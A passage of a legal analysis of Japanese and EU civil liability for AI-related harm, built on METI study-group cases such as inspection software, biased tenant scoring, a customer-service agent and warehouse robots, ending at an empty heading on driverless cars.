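The approach can leave a gap in responsibility when a person is known only locally. Suppose G, based in Tokyo, runs a national campaign with a picture that happens to resemble a television presenter known only in Hokkaido. METI thinks G may not be liable, either because it was not exploiting the presenter's appeal or because it could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. The Ministry of Justice points out that appeal limited to one region still counts, so the advertisement might well infringe the presenter's right in Hokkaido. But if G made a sensible check and F took the usual precautions, neither was negligent and the presenter gets no damages. The presenter could still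 ask a court to stop the campaign, which requires an infringement but not negligence, and could perhaps claim the licence fee that G saved as unjust enrichment.

Drawings and photographs are harder still, because copyright protects an unknown illustrator as much as a famous one. People who independently create similar pictures do not normally infringe each other's copyright. But a court may presume that an AI-generated picture was based on an existing work if it resembles that work, according to a summary of the government's position on AI and copyright. A firm could therefore infringe the copyright in a drawing that nobody on its staff had seen. An image search might find the original if the two pictures are nearly identical, but could easily miss it if the generator has changed the pose and background.

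Several of the safeguards that METI lists do little for a user who is trying to be careful. Removing celebrities' names from prompts does not help when nobody typed a name, and a warning not to infringe other people's rights does little for someone who cannot tell whose rights are at stake. Software that compares each finished picture with real celebrities would help more, and METI mentions this step for models that may still copy their training images. F is much better placed than G to do this, because it can build the check once for all its users. It can also compare the pictures with its training data, which G has never seen.

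The study group faced a similar difficulty with AI that screens applicants for rented homes. A landlord cannot tell from one applicant's score whether the system is biased against women, so METI would have the landlord ask about the model as a whole and involve staff where the risk is high. One member called this a grey area between assistive and relied-on AI. Another member thought landlords who adopt an AI's output should simply be responsible for it.

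That simpler rule would suit advertising quite well. G chose to publish the picture, earns money from the campaign, and would usually owe only the price of a licence. But making firms pay when they weren't negligent would probably require a new law.

The panel could achieve part of this through guidance. Providers could offer a similarity check, and courts could expect firms to use it before a large campaign. Firms should also keep their prompts, which METI regards as possible evidence that a likeness arose by chance. The check would catch many copies of well-known faces and published pictures, but it would miss a copy of a drawing that isn't in its database. The illustrator would then need to prove that somebody had been careless.

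## An inspection system that misses a defect

A court can blame the clothing firm for not checking one picture properly, because someone there had to choose it. That reasoning fails when a company uses AI so that nobody has to look at every picture. METI's main example of AI relied on in this way is a service that inspects handbags.

Company K inspects goods for manufacturers, using an X-ray machine and image-recognition software from a developer, J. According to METI's summary slides, the software detects about 98% of foreign objects under specified conditions. The software examines every picture first, and people review the uncertain ones. Together they find more foreign objects than people working alone, in about half the time. L, a manufacturer, has K inspect its bags. The software misses the tip of a cutter blade in one bag, and the blade injures the customer who buys the bag.

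The customer can claim from L under the Product Liability Act, however careful L was, because a bag with a blade in it has a manufacturing defect. The same would apply if L had run the AI itself. It also matters whether K and J are liable, because the customer may need to claim from them if L is insolvent, and L will want to recover what it pays. K owes a duty of care to L under their contract and to the customer in tort. METI treats the two duties alike because both depend on what K should have done.

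### The standard set by human inspectors

In 2014 the Tokyo District Court decided a dispute about human inspectors. A company had paid for an X-ray check of bags for metal, under an oral contract that did not mention accuracy. The court held that the inspectors had not promised to find every object but, because they worked by watching a monitor, had to find most of the objects that a person of average attention would normally discover.

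METI uses this ruling to decide whether K may rely on its software. The first test for relied-on AI is whether it offers a benefit that people alone could not, and the system's speed and volume satisfy it. The second test is accuracy, and the ruling shows what an ordinary worker has to achieve. A company can also pass this test with weaker software if people or other systems compensate for its weaknesses, because the test applies to the accuracy of the whole process.

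The standard may rise once better systems are common. Courts may then compare K's software with other software, and K may have to choose the better of two products. According to METI's minutes, a member of the study group asked in October 2025 whether companies might eventually have a duty to use accurate AI if most of their competitors did. Under such a duty, an inspection company that relied entirely on people could be negligent for that reason alone.

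### From checking each bag to running the system

For cases where no person makes the individual decision, METI drew on the Supreme Court's reasoning about cash machines. When a machine pays out to a thief, no bank clerk has made a mistake, so the court looked at how the bank had set up and run its system.

In 1993 the court upheld a contract term that excused a bank after someone withdrew money with a genuine card and the correct PIN. The card's magnetic strip held the PIN in coded form. A thief could read it with equipment on general sale, but only with some technical knowledge, so the court did not consider the system unsafe enough to invalidate the term. In 2003 the court added that a bank is free of negligence only if it has taken care over the whole system to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible, which includes telling depositors that machine withdrawals are available.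 Both cases concerned payments to the wrong person, not torts, but METI thinks the reasoning also suits AI.

K's duty therefore changes from looking carefully at each bag to running a good system. K must first consider whether the work suits automation and whether J's software is accurate enough for these goods. Software that detects 98% of blades overall can still miss many of one kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 bags contain blades and 40 of the blades lie behind a metal buckle. The software finds 950 of the other 960 blades but only 30 of the 40 behind buckles, where people would have found 36. K's system is better than people on average but worse for bags with buckles, so K should send pictures of those bags to its reviewers.

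To set up the system, K has to decide which pictures people should see and employ reviewers who know the work. K then has to monitor the system, because accuracy can change with updates, further training or a new kind of bag. K could put 100 bags with planted blades through the machine every month. If the software finds 98 in March and 89 in April, K has a warning and should send more pictures to reviewers, tell J and look for the cause. If K carries on as before and a blade gets through in May, K is probably negligent, even though it chose good software.

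METI's list also includes keeping the X-ray pictures, the software's decisions and the reviewers' results. METI suggests training the software on objects it has missed, but warns that continued training can make a system less accurate. K would therefore be wise to repeat its tests after each update.

METI thinks K is not negligent just because the software missed a blade, as long as K has done what it reasonably could. K has no duty to have people check every picture. One member of the study group warned against applying this result too widely, because K is responsible only for the inspection it agreed to do, which keeps its duty fairly modest.

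### What the developer owes

J's duties are stricter than those of a developer of assistive AI, because no person checks the software's output before it can lead to harm. METI expects J to reduce misses as far as it reasonably can. J should test the software in conditions close to those in K's building and find out which sizes, positions and materials cause misses. It should also tell K about these limits and explain where people need to step in.

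METI would judge the software's accuracy by the standard of an ordinary worker, taking into account what J promised K. If the software meets that standard and J's promise, J is unlikely to be liable to the customer. The contract is a sensible guide if J promised more accuracy than an ordinary worker could achieve. But if J and K agreed on less, the contract should not help J, because the customer had no say in it.

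J may know more about the risks than K does. A member of the study group pointed out that a developer may supply several companies in similar fields. If three of them report missed blades behind buckles, J can see a pattern that no single company can. J should then warn K, even if K has not yet had a problem.

### Twenty blades and nobody at fault

Suppose K inspects a million bags and 1,000 of them contain a blade. These figures, and those below, are invented. K's software clears 990,000 bags, including 20 with blades, and sends the other 10,000 to reviewers, who find all 980 remaining blades. K's system therefore misses 20 blades, while careful people working without the software would miss 100.

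One of those 20 injures a customer. J tested its software properly and explained its limits. K chose the software sensibly, tested it every month and had no warning. Neither was negligent, although the software made a mistake.

L still has to compensate the customer because the blade was in a product, and L may be unable to recover the money from anyone. But many systems that people rely on do not check products. In the 1993 cash machine case, the bank's system was safe enough, so the depositor bore the loss. The Diet changed this in 2005 with a law that makes banks compensate most victims of forged and stolen cash cards. No such law exists for AI in general, so a bank customer who loses money because a well-run fraud detector missed a suspicious transfer may have no claim.

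### Should K have checked again?

It would have been impractical for K's staff to check the pictures the software had cleared. At ten seconds a picture, this would have taken 2,750 hours. A reviewer would have seen almost 50,000 harmless bags for every blade, and few people could stay alert for that long.

A member of the study group made a similar point in October. The member said cognitive science research shows that people pay less attention when they work with advanced AI, and that training does not prevent this. It would therefore be wrong, the member said, to call users negligent just because they did not notice what an accurate system missed. The member also mentioned the lawsuit abroad over the doctor who rejected an AI's correct diagnosis.

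The same can happen at K. If its reviewers wrongly overrule the software on 5% of the 980 bags with blades, 49 more blades reach the shops, more than twice as many as the software missed. A rule that encouraged reviewers to trust themselves over the software could therefore injure more people. Reviewers still need to be able to overrule it, because most of the 10,000 pictures show harmless bags.

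Members disagreed about how this should affect liability. *令和7年度技術開発調査等推進事業（AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する調査研究及び研究会運営）調査報告書* (2026), by Mizuho Research & Technologies, the consultancy that ran the meetings for METI, records one member's proposal from August 2025 to reduce the duty of care for people who use very accurate AI, so that they could trust it unless it was obviously wrong. The member also wanted to protect developers whose AI performed well enough, since they might otherwise be too cautious to build it. In October, other members replied that relying on AI changes the duty of care without reducing it.

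The second view prevailed in the guidance, and it is the better one. K benefits greatly from its software and can reasonably put some of that gain into testing it. If the law reduced K's duty because the software was accurate, K would have less reason to check whether it was still accurate.

This solution does not help people who use assistive AI, because they must still check each result even though their attention declines in the same way. A member suggested that the main duty of doctors and lawyers should be to decide well how to use AI in their field. Otsuka, the group's chair, replied that most civil law scholars still hold the professional responsible for the final judgement. METI recorded the suggestion for further study.

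### The injured person's side

A cut hand hurts as much whether an inspector was daydreaming or a well-run system made a rare mistake, and the victim did nothing to cause either. METI's approach gives good reasons not to blame K, but they don't justify making the victim bear the cost.

That cost may be small when K spreads it over all its work. Suppose one missed blade in ten injures somebody and each injury costs 1 million yen. K's 20 misses would cause two injuries, and paying for both would cost 2 yen per bag. K could add that to its price or buy insurance, but a victim who had to pay 1 million yen alone could not spread the cost.

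However, if K had to pay for every miss by its software but only for negligent misses by its human inspectors, the software would bring it more liability despite being safer. Careful inspectors would miss 100 blades, which would injure ten customers, and K would owe nothing. At 2 yen per bag, the extra liability would hardly matter to K, which also saves half the inspection time, but it could matter where each miss causes a very expensive accident. If the panel wants to require payment without negligence, it should consider applying the rule to the whole inspection service, whether software or people do the work.

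### When the system was not good enough

Even a victim who shows that K was careless may fail to show that the carelessness caused the harm. METI gives the example of a company that should have used AI with 90% accuracy but used a system with 70%. The system misses an object that an ordinary person would have seen, but the more accurate system might have missed it too.

Suppose 100 bags contain blades. The poor system misses 30, and a proper system would have missed 10. If the proper system finds everything the poor one does, 20 of the 30 misses were avoidable. The chance that K's poor choice caused any particular victim's injury is then two-thirds, which may fall short of the high degree of probability that Japanese courts require. All 30 victims could therefore lose their claims, although K's negligence certainly injured 20 of them.

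Some members proposed compensation in proportion to the probability. Courts have occasionally done this in cases about Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by industrial pollution. In 1994 the Osaka District Court awarded some claimants between 15% and 40% of the standard amount, according to how likely they were to have the disease. If each of the 30 victims in the bag example had lost 1 million yen, each would receive about 667,000 yen. K would pay 20 million yen in all, which equals the harm it caused. METI doubts that courts could use this method widely, partly because they rarely have such reliable probabilities.

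If K has kept the X-ray picture, there is a simpler test in this case. An expert can run the picture through a system of the proper standard and see whether it detects the blade. Keeping the pictures could therefore decide the case for or against K.

### A tenant refused by software

A further difficulty is that a customer who is refused may not know that anything went wrong. In METI's example, a company that rents out homes across Japan uses AI to score applicants. The software is heavily biased against women. Its developer knows this, but neither corrects it nor tells the rental company. An employee of the rental company notices that it is rejecting an unusually high share of women, but accepts the software's score and turns a woman down.

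Although this software could do most of the judging of applicants, METI classes it as assistive AI because a person should check that its results do not discriminate.

Landlords may generally choose their tenants, and unequal treatment is not automatically unlawful. Courts consider how much the applicant's characteristics matter to the contract, how badly the refusal affects the applicant, and whether the purpose is reasonable and the method suits it. In 2002 the Sapporo District Court ruled against a public bath that refused all foreigners because some bathers had behaved badly. The bath should have dealt with those individuals. Tokyo courts, however, allowed a bank to require permanent residence for a home loan, because recovering a long-term debt from someone who had left Japan would be expensive.

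In both cases everyone knew the reason for the refusal, because the bath had a rule about foreigners and the bank had one about residence. But a score from a machine-learning system combines many factors, and often nobody can say which of them decided the result. According to METI's *第3回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the December meeting, a member concluded that courts would have to rely on statistical bias instead. The legal fault would lie in how the developer controlled the software and how the landlord checked it.

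METI describes three measures a court could use:

- Equal opportunity compares how many suitable applicants the software accepts in each group.
- Calibration tests whether the same score means the same thing for each group. A score of 0.8 should indicate the same chance of being a good tenant for a man as for a woman.
- Demographic parity compares the share of all applicants accepted. METI advises caution with this measure, because the groups may differ in income or in other ways that matter.

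METI illustrates the first measure with software that accepts 80% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women. If 800 suitable men and 800 suitable women apply, the software wrongly refuses 160 men and 320 women. If it had accepted women at the same rate as men, half of those 320 women would have got a home. This gap is strong evidence that the software treats women worse, though it does not show which of the 320 it would otherwise have accepted.

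The landlord can still try to justify a gap of this kind by showing that the software measured something relevant, such as the ability to pay rent, and that no fairer method was available. Removing sex from the data does not settle the matter, because job type or income can stand in for it. METI gives weight to steps that reduce the harm, such as correcting the training data, having people decide borderline cases and letting applicants challenge a refusal.

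The bias in METI's example served no purpose, so the landlord is in a weak position. When the landlord saw rejections rise, it could have asked the developer for information and then demanded a correction, switched software or had people make the decisions. The developer knew even more and is probably negligent too.

In a second version of the case, both companies were careful, but the software gradually learned to treat living in a certain area as a risk. They found the problem through monitoring and had people assess applicants from that area. METI would not blame either company for failing to foresee the bias at the start. They had to act once they could have recognised it, which may be earlier for the developer because it understands the software better.

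Applicants refused in the meantime may get nothing, even if the refusals were unlawful. The study group's argument that users should simply answer for the results they adopt is stronger here than in the bag case. The customer with the cut hand can claim from L, but the tenant has no manufacturer of a defective product to turn to. The landlord also chose to accept or refuse applicants based on a score it couldn't explain.

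Causation is also harder to prove, because a rental application has no correct answer for an expert to find, as there is when checking an old X-ray image for a blade. Members doubted that courts could apply the Minamata approach to a refused contract. One thought that judges would instead infer from skewed training data that the software had discriminated, and leave the developer to disprove it.

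The tenant first has to suspect discrimination. One refusal looks like bad luck, and members thought such a case would more likely come to light through a whistleblower or social media. If many landlords use the same software, an applicant may receive ten refusals and think that ten people made separate decisions. METI treats these repeated refusals as a greater harm, because the applicant has fewer homes left to apply for. One member doubted that private lawsuits could deal with the problem and suggested public regulation as well.

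### The customer-service agent

METI included only one case about AI agents and called it supplementary. The ministry thought the technology was too varied, and its risks too dependent on how companies use it, to work out each party's liability in detail.

A company that sells online courses uses an agent to answer customers' questions. The agent can look up information outside the company. A customer asks whether a course qualifies for a public subsidy, and the agent wrongly says that it does. The customer enrols but never receives the subsidy.

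METI thinks the agent could be either type of AI. Staff alone could hardly provide short waiting times and answers at night, so the agent may pass the first test for relied-on AI. The second test depends on the accuracy of the whole service, including whether the agent hands difficult questions to a person. METI sets a high standard here because a subsidy can decide whether someone buys the course.

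If the agent passes, the seller must show that it set up and ran the service properly. The seller should correct errors that customers report, and METI gives considerable weight to warning customers in advance that they are talking to an AI that may be wrong. The developer should design the agent to handle outside information properly and explain when a person needs to take over.

If the agent is not accurate enough, METI treats it as assistive, even if the seller calls it autonomous. The seller should then have had employees check the agent's answers, and may be liable if those employees passed on a mistake or if there were too few of them to check.

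The warning should not count for too much. The customer asked a specific question about money, and the seller was in a much better position to find the answer. A customer who reads a general notice that AI makes mistakes still does not know that this answer is wrong. In *Moffatt*, the Canadian tribunal did not accept that a passenger should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website.

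The customer may not need to prove negligence, because the right to cancel under the Consumer Contract Act applies even if the business made its false statement by honest mistake. The subsidy probably counts as an important matter, because it determines how much the customer ends up paying for the course. By cancelling, the customer would get the fee back, but would not recover other losses, such as a place given up on a different course.

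METI's case covers an agent that gives a wrong answer, but not one that spends too much or fails to cancel a hotel room. METI also defines a user as a business, which excludes the person who asked for 20,000-yen earphones. K can plant blades in test bags and hire reviewers, but nobody can expect a consumer to test a shopping app that way. For consumers, most of the duty to set up and monitor the system would have to pass to the provider, and the panel could usefully say so.

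METI also does not explain how to divide liability when one company built the model, another turned it into an agent and a third supplied the information the agent found. Shirane and Yasuda commented that some systems may not fit either of METI's types, and that companies will have to wait for court rulings to learn exactly how much care they owe.

### What following the government's guidelines is worth

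The government's AI guidelines for business offer companies more practical instructions. They were first published in April 2024 and reached version 1.2 in March 2026. They are voluntary and apply to developers, providers and business users. The basic method is to analyse a system's risks, design ways to manage them, monitor the results and make improvements. Mizuho Research & Technologies noted that it was unclear how following the guidelines would affect a company's liability.

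METI says that following the guidelines can help a company but does not decide the case. To judge negligence, a court asks whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable steps to avoid it. If the company investigated the risks as the guidelines recommend and something very unusual still happened, this suggests that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it found a risk and dealt with it sensibly, this suggests that it took reasonable steps. A company that ignored a recommendation is not automatically negligent, because the guidelines contain far more measures than any one system needs.

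METI takes the same view of certificates. Checking whether J has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would count in K's favour. But a certificate describes how J manages its work and does not show that the software can find a blade behind a buckle. K would still need to compare J's test results with its own goods.

Medical law is an example of how a stronger rule could work. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that a doctor who causes an accident by ignoring the instructions supplied with a drug is presumed negligent unless there was a good reason for ignoring them. Those instructions may specify exactly when to check a patient's blood pressure. The AI guidelines are too general for such a presumption, because "monitor the system" can mean a test every day or every year.

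A presumption would be fairer for a few specific duties. The panel could recommend one for companies that rely on AI for safety checks but keep no record of the results, or that keep using a system after their own tests show it has become less accurate than people. A careful company could meet both duties at little cost. The injured customer could also ask for a specific record, K's test results from the month K inspected the bag.

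## A machine with faulty software

The customer who cut a hand on the blade could claim from the bag's maker without proving negligence, because the law treats a bag as a product. A robot is also a product, but software alone probably isn't. Someone harmed by a programming error can therefore claim without proving negligence if the software was part of a robot, but would probably have to prove it if the software was supplied on its own.

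### What the Product Liability Act covers

The *Product Liability Act* (1994), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, has six articles and covers only movable goods. It lets the victim of a defect sue the manufacturer, the importer, or a company that put its own name on the product as its maker. Being able to sue the importer or the named company helps when the factory is abroad. If a robot burns out and damages only itself, the Act doesn't apply, and the owner has to rely on the contract of sale.

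To decide how safe a product should have been, courts consider what kind of product it is, how people can be expected to use it and when the manufacturer delivered it.

The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at delivery. A company that made only a component is also not liable if it proves that the defect arose solely because it followed the finished product manufacturer's design instructions, and that it was not negligent.

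An injured person has five years to claim after learning of the harm and who is liable for it. For property damage, the limit is three years. Both kinds of claim normally expire ten years after delivery, with an exception for illnesses that take time to appear.

### A robot that does not stop

One of METI's seven cases involves AI in a physical machine. M, a manufacturer, sells a self-driving transport robot to N, a logistics company. The robot weighs several hundred kilograms when loaded and moves around N's warehouse at 1.2 metres a second, about walking pace. It hits an employee, V. State workplace accident insurance pays for V's treatment and some other losses, and V has to claim the rest from M or N.

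In the first version, V walks into the robot's path at an ordinary pace. The robot has a protective stop that meets the Japanese industrial standard and should have prevented the collision, but a software bug keeps it from working properly in certain conditions.

METI considered two tests that lawyers have proposed for driverless cars. The first compares accident rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that forklifts used to hit six people a year in this warehouse and the robots hit two. The robots look safe by this test, even though the one that hit V was not working as designed. The second test compares what the robot did with what a human would have done in the same situation, and a forklift driver would probably have seen V and stopped.

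METI thought neither test was enough alone, because these robots are too new for good statistics and a forklift is a different machine. The main question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. A robot without the bug is clearly such a design, so M's robot is probably defective. N is probably not liable, because it could hardly have planned for a basic safety function to fail.

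In the second version, N has neglected to clean the robot's sensors, although M explained the risk and the necessary maintenance. M should have foreseen that some customers would be careless and built in something that detects a weak sensor and warns the user. If M did that, the robot is probably not defective, and V's claim is against N for failing to keep the workplace safe.

In the third accident, V is dealing with an unexpected problem in the warehouse, and the robot's image-recognition AI does not recognise V's unusual outline as a person. V then moves suddenly in front of the robot. The protective stop works, but too late to avoid a collision. METI thinks a defect is unlikely if M had made reasonable efforts to improve the AI and test it in realistic conditions. It would not call the AI's mistake a bug, because nobody can guarantee that image recognition will always be right. N may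 be liable for leaving the robots running while its staff dealt with the problem.

V has a better claim after an ordinary bug than after a machine-learning model's mistake. Every copy of a program is the same, so software hardly ever has a manufacturing defect like the blade in the bag, where one item differs from the rest. V normally has to argue that the design or the warnings were defective. If a court asks which better design M could reasonably have chosen, it is close to asking whether M was careless. M can remove a known bug, but it may have no reasonable way to build a model that recognises everybody in every position.

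M could also argue that nobody could have detected the defect. According to METI, no Japanese court has yet accepted this defence, but AI could produce the first successful case because its behaviour is partly unpredictable. The defence should still be difficult, because detectability depends on the established knowledge in society as a whole, even if M's engineers had never heard of it. If a day of testing with people carrying ladders and boxes would have revealed the problem, M cannot claim that it was undetectable just because M did not run the test.

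### The same model on a website

In another version of METI's case, the robot has a touch panel with an AI that diagnoses faults using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The robot's battery overheats. The AI takes account of the temperature alert, but still tells a worker to switch off the safeguard that prevents charging. The worker obeys, the robot catches fire, and the fire spreads to N's goods.

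METI would apply the Product Liability Act even if the language model ran on a remote server. M supplies the robot and the AI as one system, and the worker reads the advice on the robot's panel. A fault in the advice can therefore be a defect in the robot.

Suppose that M also offers the model as an online service to owners of other companies' robots. A worker reads the same advice on a laptop, and the same kind of fire follows. M has not supplied this customer with a movable thing, so the Act probably does not apply, and the customer must rely on the contract or prove negligence. A touch panel seems a weak reason to treat the two cases so differently when the model, the mistake and the damage are the same.

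METI's reasoning could support either answer in some cases, such as when M gives its robot customers a phone app instead of a panel. The app and the robot still work as one system, but the advice no longer appears on anything M manufactured.

A separate developer's liability can depend, just as oddly, on how it delivers the software. If a company builds the diagnostic AI into a panel and sells the panels to M, it has manufactured a movable and may be liable to the victim. If it lets M download the same software instead, it has not manufactured a movable and is not liable on that basis. The victim can still sue M, but the difference matters if M is insolvent.

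Even for the robot's own panel, whether the bad advice is a defect depends on how M presents the AI. If M offers it as something workers can rely on, a court can compare its advice with that of an ordinary technician, who would not tell anyone to charge an overheating battery. If M offers it only as assistance and explains its limits clearly, METI thinks the bad advice alone is probably not a defect. But M may still be liable for letting an ordinary worker switch off such an important safeguard. This seems right, since a lock on that setting would have prevented the fire whatever the AI wrote.

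### An update after the sale

The Act works well for products like toasters, which don't change after they leave the factory. But suppose M's robot works safely for two years, and then M sends it an update containing the bug that stops it from braking. V is hurt the next day. Courts ask whether a product was defective when it was delivered, and this robot had no defect then.

METI's study group offered two answers. Under the stricter reading of the Act, the later bug does not count unless the robot already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. Other members would count everything up to the last update if the manufacturer planned from the start to update the product. M controls the updates, and new software can change the robot's behaviour so much that M has in effect delivered it again.

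The second reading is better for victims and makes more practical sense. Under the first, M would be strictly liable for a bug it shipped with the robot on Monday but not for one it sent on Tuesday. But "delivery" in the Civil Code means handing over possession of a thing, and N has had the robot all along.

One member went further and suggested treating delivery as continuous while the robot is in use. M could then be liable without negligence for failing to send an update that the robot needed to be safe. Under the other readings, the victim would usually have to show that M was negligent in leaving the robot as it was.

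METI did not address how the ten-year limit applies to software updates. If M delivers a robot in 2027 and a faulty update causes an injury in 2038, the claim has expired before the accident happens. A court that treats the update as a new delivery could logically restart the ten years, but that would be a very broad reading of a short statute.

### What the European Union changed

The European Union has settled several of these points in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive. A directive sets goals that member states' laws must achieve. This one replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

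The directive's definition of a product now includes software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), an overview for the privacy association IAPP, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. M's online diagnostic service, like its robot, would therefore fall under the directive. The developer of a faulty component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished machine, even if the component is only code.

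Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, while the product is under its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. M would be liable for the faulty update and could also be liable for not sending a necessary one.

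Member states had until 9 December 2026 to change their laws, and many were late. By about August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve of the 27 had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), so at least four states acted in time. Austria did not publish a draft until 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

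The delay matters to victims because they generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. An Austrian hurt by faulty software during the delay would have to argue from the old law, although courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Who has to explain the accident

V knows that the robot did not stop but has no way of knowing why. M has the source code, and either M or N has the logs. In Japan, V can ask the court to order a company to produce documents. If M objects that they contain trade secrets, the court weighs the harm of disclosure against V's need for the evidence. If M disobeys an order, the court may accept V's claims about the documents as true.

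A member of METI's study group worried that companies would rather pay than disclose what went wrong. V would get the money, but nobody outside M would learn about the bug, and it might injure someone in another warehouse. The member wanted regulators to have their own way of collecting this information.

Japanese courts also sometimes infer a defect if the victim used a product normally and something abnormal then caused harm. The Sendai High Court did this in 2010 for a mobile phone that burned its owner's leg. This inference should work for a robot that suddenly speeds across an empty floor. It works less well for one that brakes late in a busy aisle, because glare, a wet floor or a bug could each be the cause. METI accepts that V might then have to prove that the robot had departed from its intended design. Another member thought the law needed a rule for this kind of technical complexity.

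The European directive has such a rule. A victim who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so M could not just hand over a million lines of logs. The court presumes that the robot was defective if M fails to disclose what it must, or if V proves an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.

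V may still be unable to prove the defect after seeing the evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and V shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. Under the same approach, it can presume that the defect caused the injury. For example, V might show that three other robots were late to brake in the week after the same update. M could rebut the presumption by showing that V's robot had never installed the update.

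Even this rule may differ between countries. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts used less demanding language than "excessive difficulties" and doubted whether the directive allowed that.

### The same accidents under both laws

The table applies both systems to the warehouse accidents and a few others. It assumes that the product falls under the new European rules and that the country concerned has adopted them.

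| What happens | Japan's Product Liability Act | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| A bug present at delivery injures V | M is probably liable | M is probably liable, and V has more help with proof |
| A later update introduces the bug | Disputed | M is probably liable |
| M fails to send a necessary safety update | Disputed, and V may have to prove negligence | M can be liable while it controls the product |
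| The panel's advice causes a fire that destroys N's goods | M can be liable to N | N has no claim |
| An online service gives advice that causes a fire in a private home | Probably not covered | The service's manufacturer can be liable |
| Software deletes somebody's family photographs | Probably not covered | The manufacturer can be liable |
| A shopping agent spends 30,000 yen too much | Not covered | Not covered |

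Japanese law is more generous to N than the directive, because Japan's Act protects companies as well as people. The directive gives rights only to natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so under it N would need another ground for its claim, such as its contract with M. Japan also gives an injured person five years to sue after learning the necessary facts, while the directive gives three. Both have a general ten-year limit. The European limit restarts after a substantial modification of the product but not after an ordinary update, so somebody hurt by an update in the eleventh year could have no claim even under the newer law.

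Europe treats software as a product, but its directive would not help the person who asked for 20,000-yen earphones or the guest whose hotel room was not cancelled. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If the panel extended the Product Liability Act to software on the same terms, it would still have to resolve most of its shopping cases through contract law.

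### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission had planned a second law for some of the other losses. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

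This could have helped the woman whom the biased rental software rejected. She suffered no injury or property damage, so product liability would not help her, but she might have obtained the developer's test results and relied on the presumption.

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so in October. Opponents had argued that the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act already did enough, and the Commission was by then trying to reduce regulation for businesses. The rejected tenant now depends on each country's ordinary liability and discrimination law. Japan has no complete European system for AI liability to copy, because the EU has finished only the part about products.

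### Should Japan treat software as a product?

The best reason to do so is that the maker controls the software and the victim usually cannot examine it. N can clean a sensor or move a shelf, but only M can correct the braking code. M can also spread the cost of accidents across all its customers, much as the handbag inspectors could. Under strict liability, V would not have to prove that M was careless, but would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury. Adding the word "software" to the Act without also giving victims help with proof would leave many of them with a right they could not use.

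Businesses can reasonably object to the cost. Suppose a developer sells an app to 10,000 people for 300 yen each, for a total of 3 million yen. One serious injury could cost ten times as much. Large companies can insure against this more easily than a lone developer can. Alex Januschewsky, an Austrian who was about to test a first app for other users, argued that such small developers should worry more about product liability than about the AI Act. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) also points out that Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

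That concern is fair, but an email app is very unlikely to injure anyone. A Japanese version could at first hold developers liable only for physical injury or property damage, and not for lost data. The cost would then fall mostly on makers of software that can start fires or move heavy machines, and they should have insurance anyway.

Foreign services are another difficulty. The Japanese business association 新経済連盟 had already warned that stricter consumer rules might burden only honest domestic companies. The European Parliament and Council partly addressed this by letting victims sue an importer or a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. In some cases, victims can also sue a distributor or online marketplace that fails to identify anyone responsible. Japan's Act already covers importers, but a program that users download directly from abroad may have no importer.

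Open-source developers deserve different treatment because they often earn nothing from their code and cannot control who uses it. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer shares a navigation program and a company builds it into a robot, the company remains liable for the robot. This division is sensible, since the company can test the code in its own machine and include the risk in its price. The boundary will be harder to draw when a company gives away an AI model to attract customers for its paid services.

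The most difficult objection for general-purpose AI is that the user helps determine the result. A robot's braking software has one job, but a language model may be asked about batteries and then asked to write a wedding speech. Its answer depends partly on what the user asks and leaves out. If the worker tells the AI that the temperature sensor is broken when it isn't, the AI's advice to ignore the sensor looks much less like a defect.

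Strict liability can take this into account, because the victim has to show more than a bad answer. Courts in both systems consider foreseeable use and can reduce compensation when the victim was also at fault. But judges would have to decide how much safety people may expect from a product with almost unlimited uses, which they have little experience of doing. It would therefore be sensible to begin with software that a company supplies for a particular task, such as diagnosing robots, and leave general chatbots until later.

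Extending the Act to stand-alone software would need a vote in the Diet. The panel could deal with updates sooner by recommending guidance that adopts the second reading from METI's study group. Judges could reject that reading, but a manufacturer that can still change a robot after selling it has a weak argument that it should be liable only for the version it first delivered.

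## Driverless cars: compensation, records and accident investigation

A pedestrian hit by a car in Japan can usually collect compensation first, leaving companies to argue about the cause later, whereas the warehouse worker has to show what was wrong with the robot before its manufacturer owes anything. The pedestrian's claim rests on the Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents of 1955, which makes whoever runs the car liable, whether or not that person was driving. The Act therefore still applies when nobody is driving.

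### Who pays when a car injures someone

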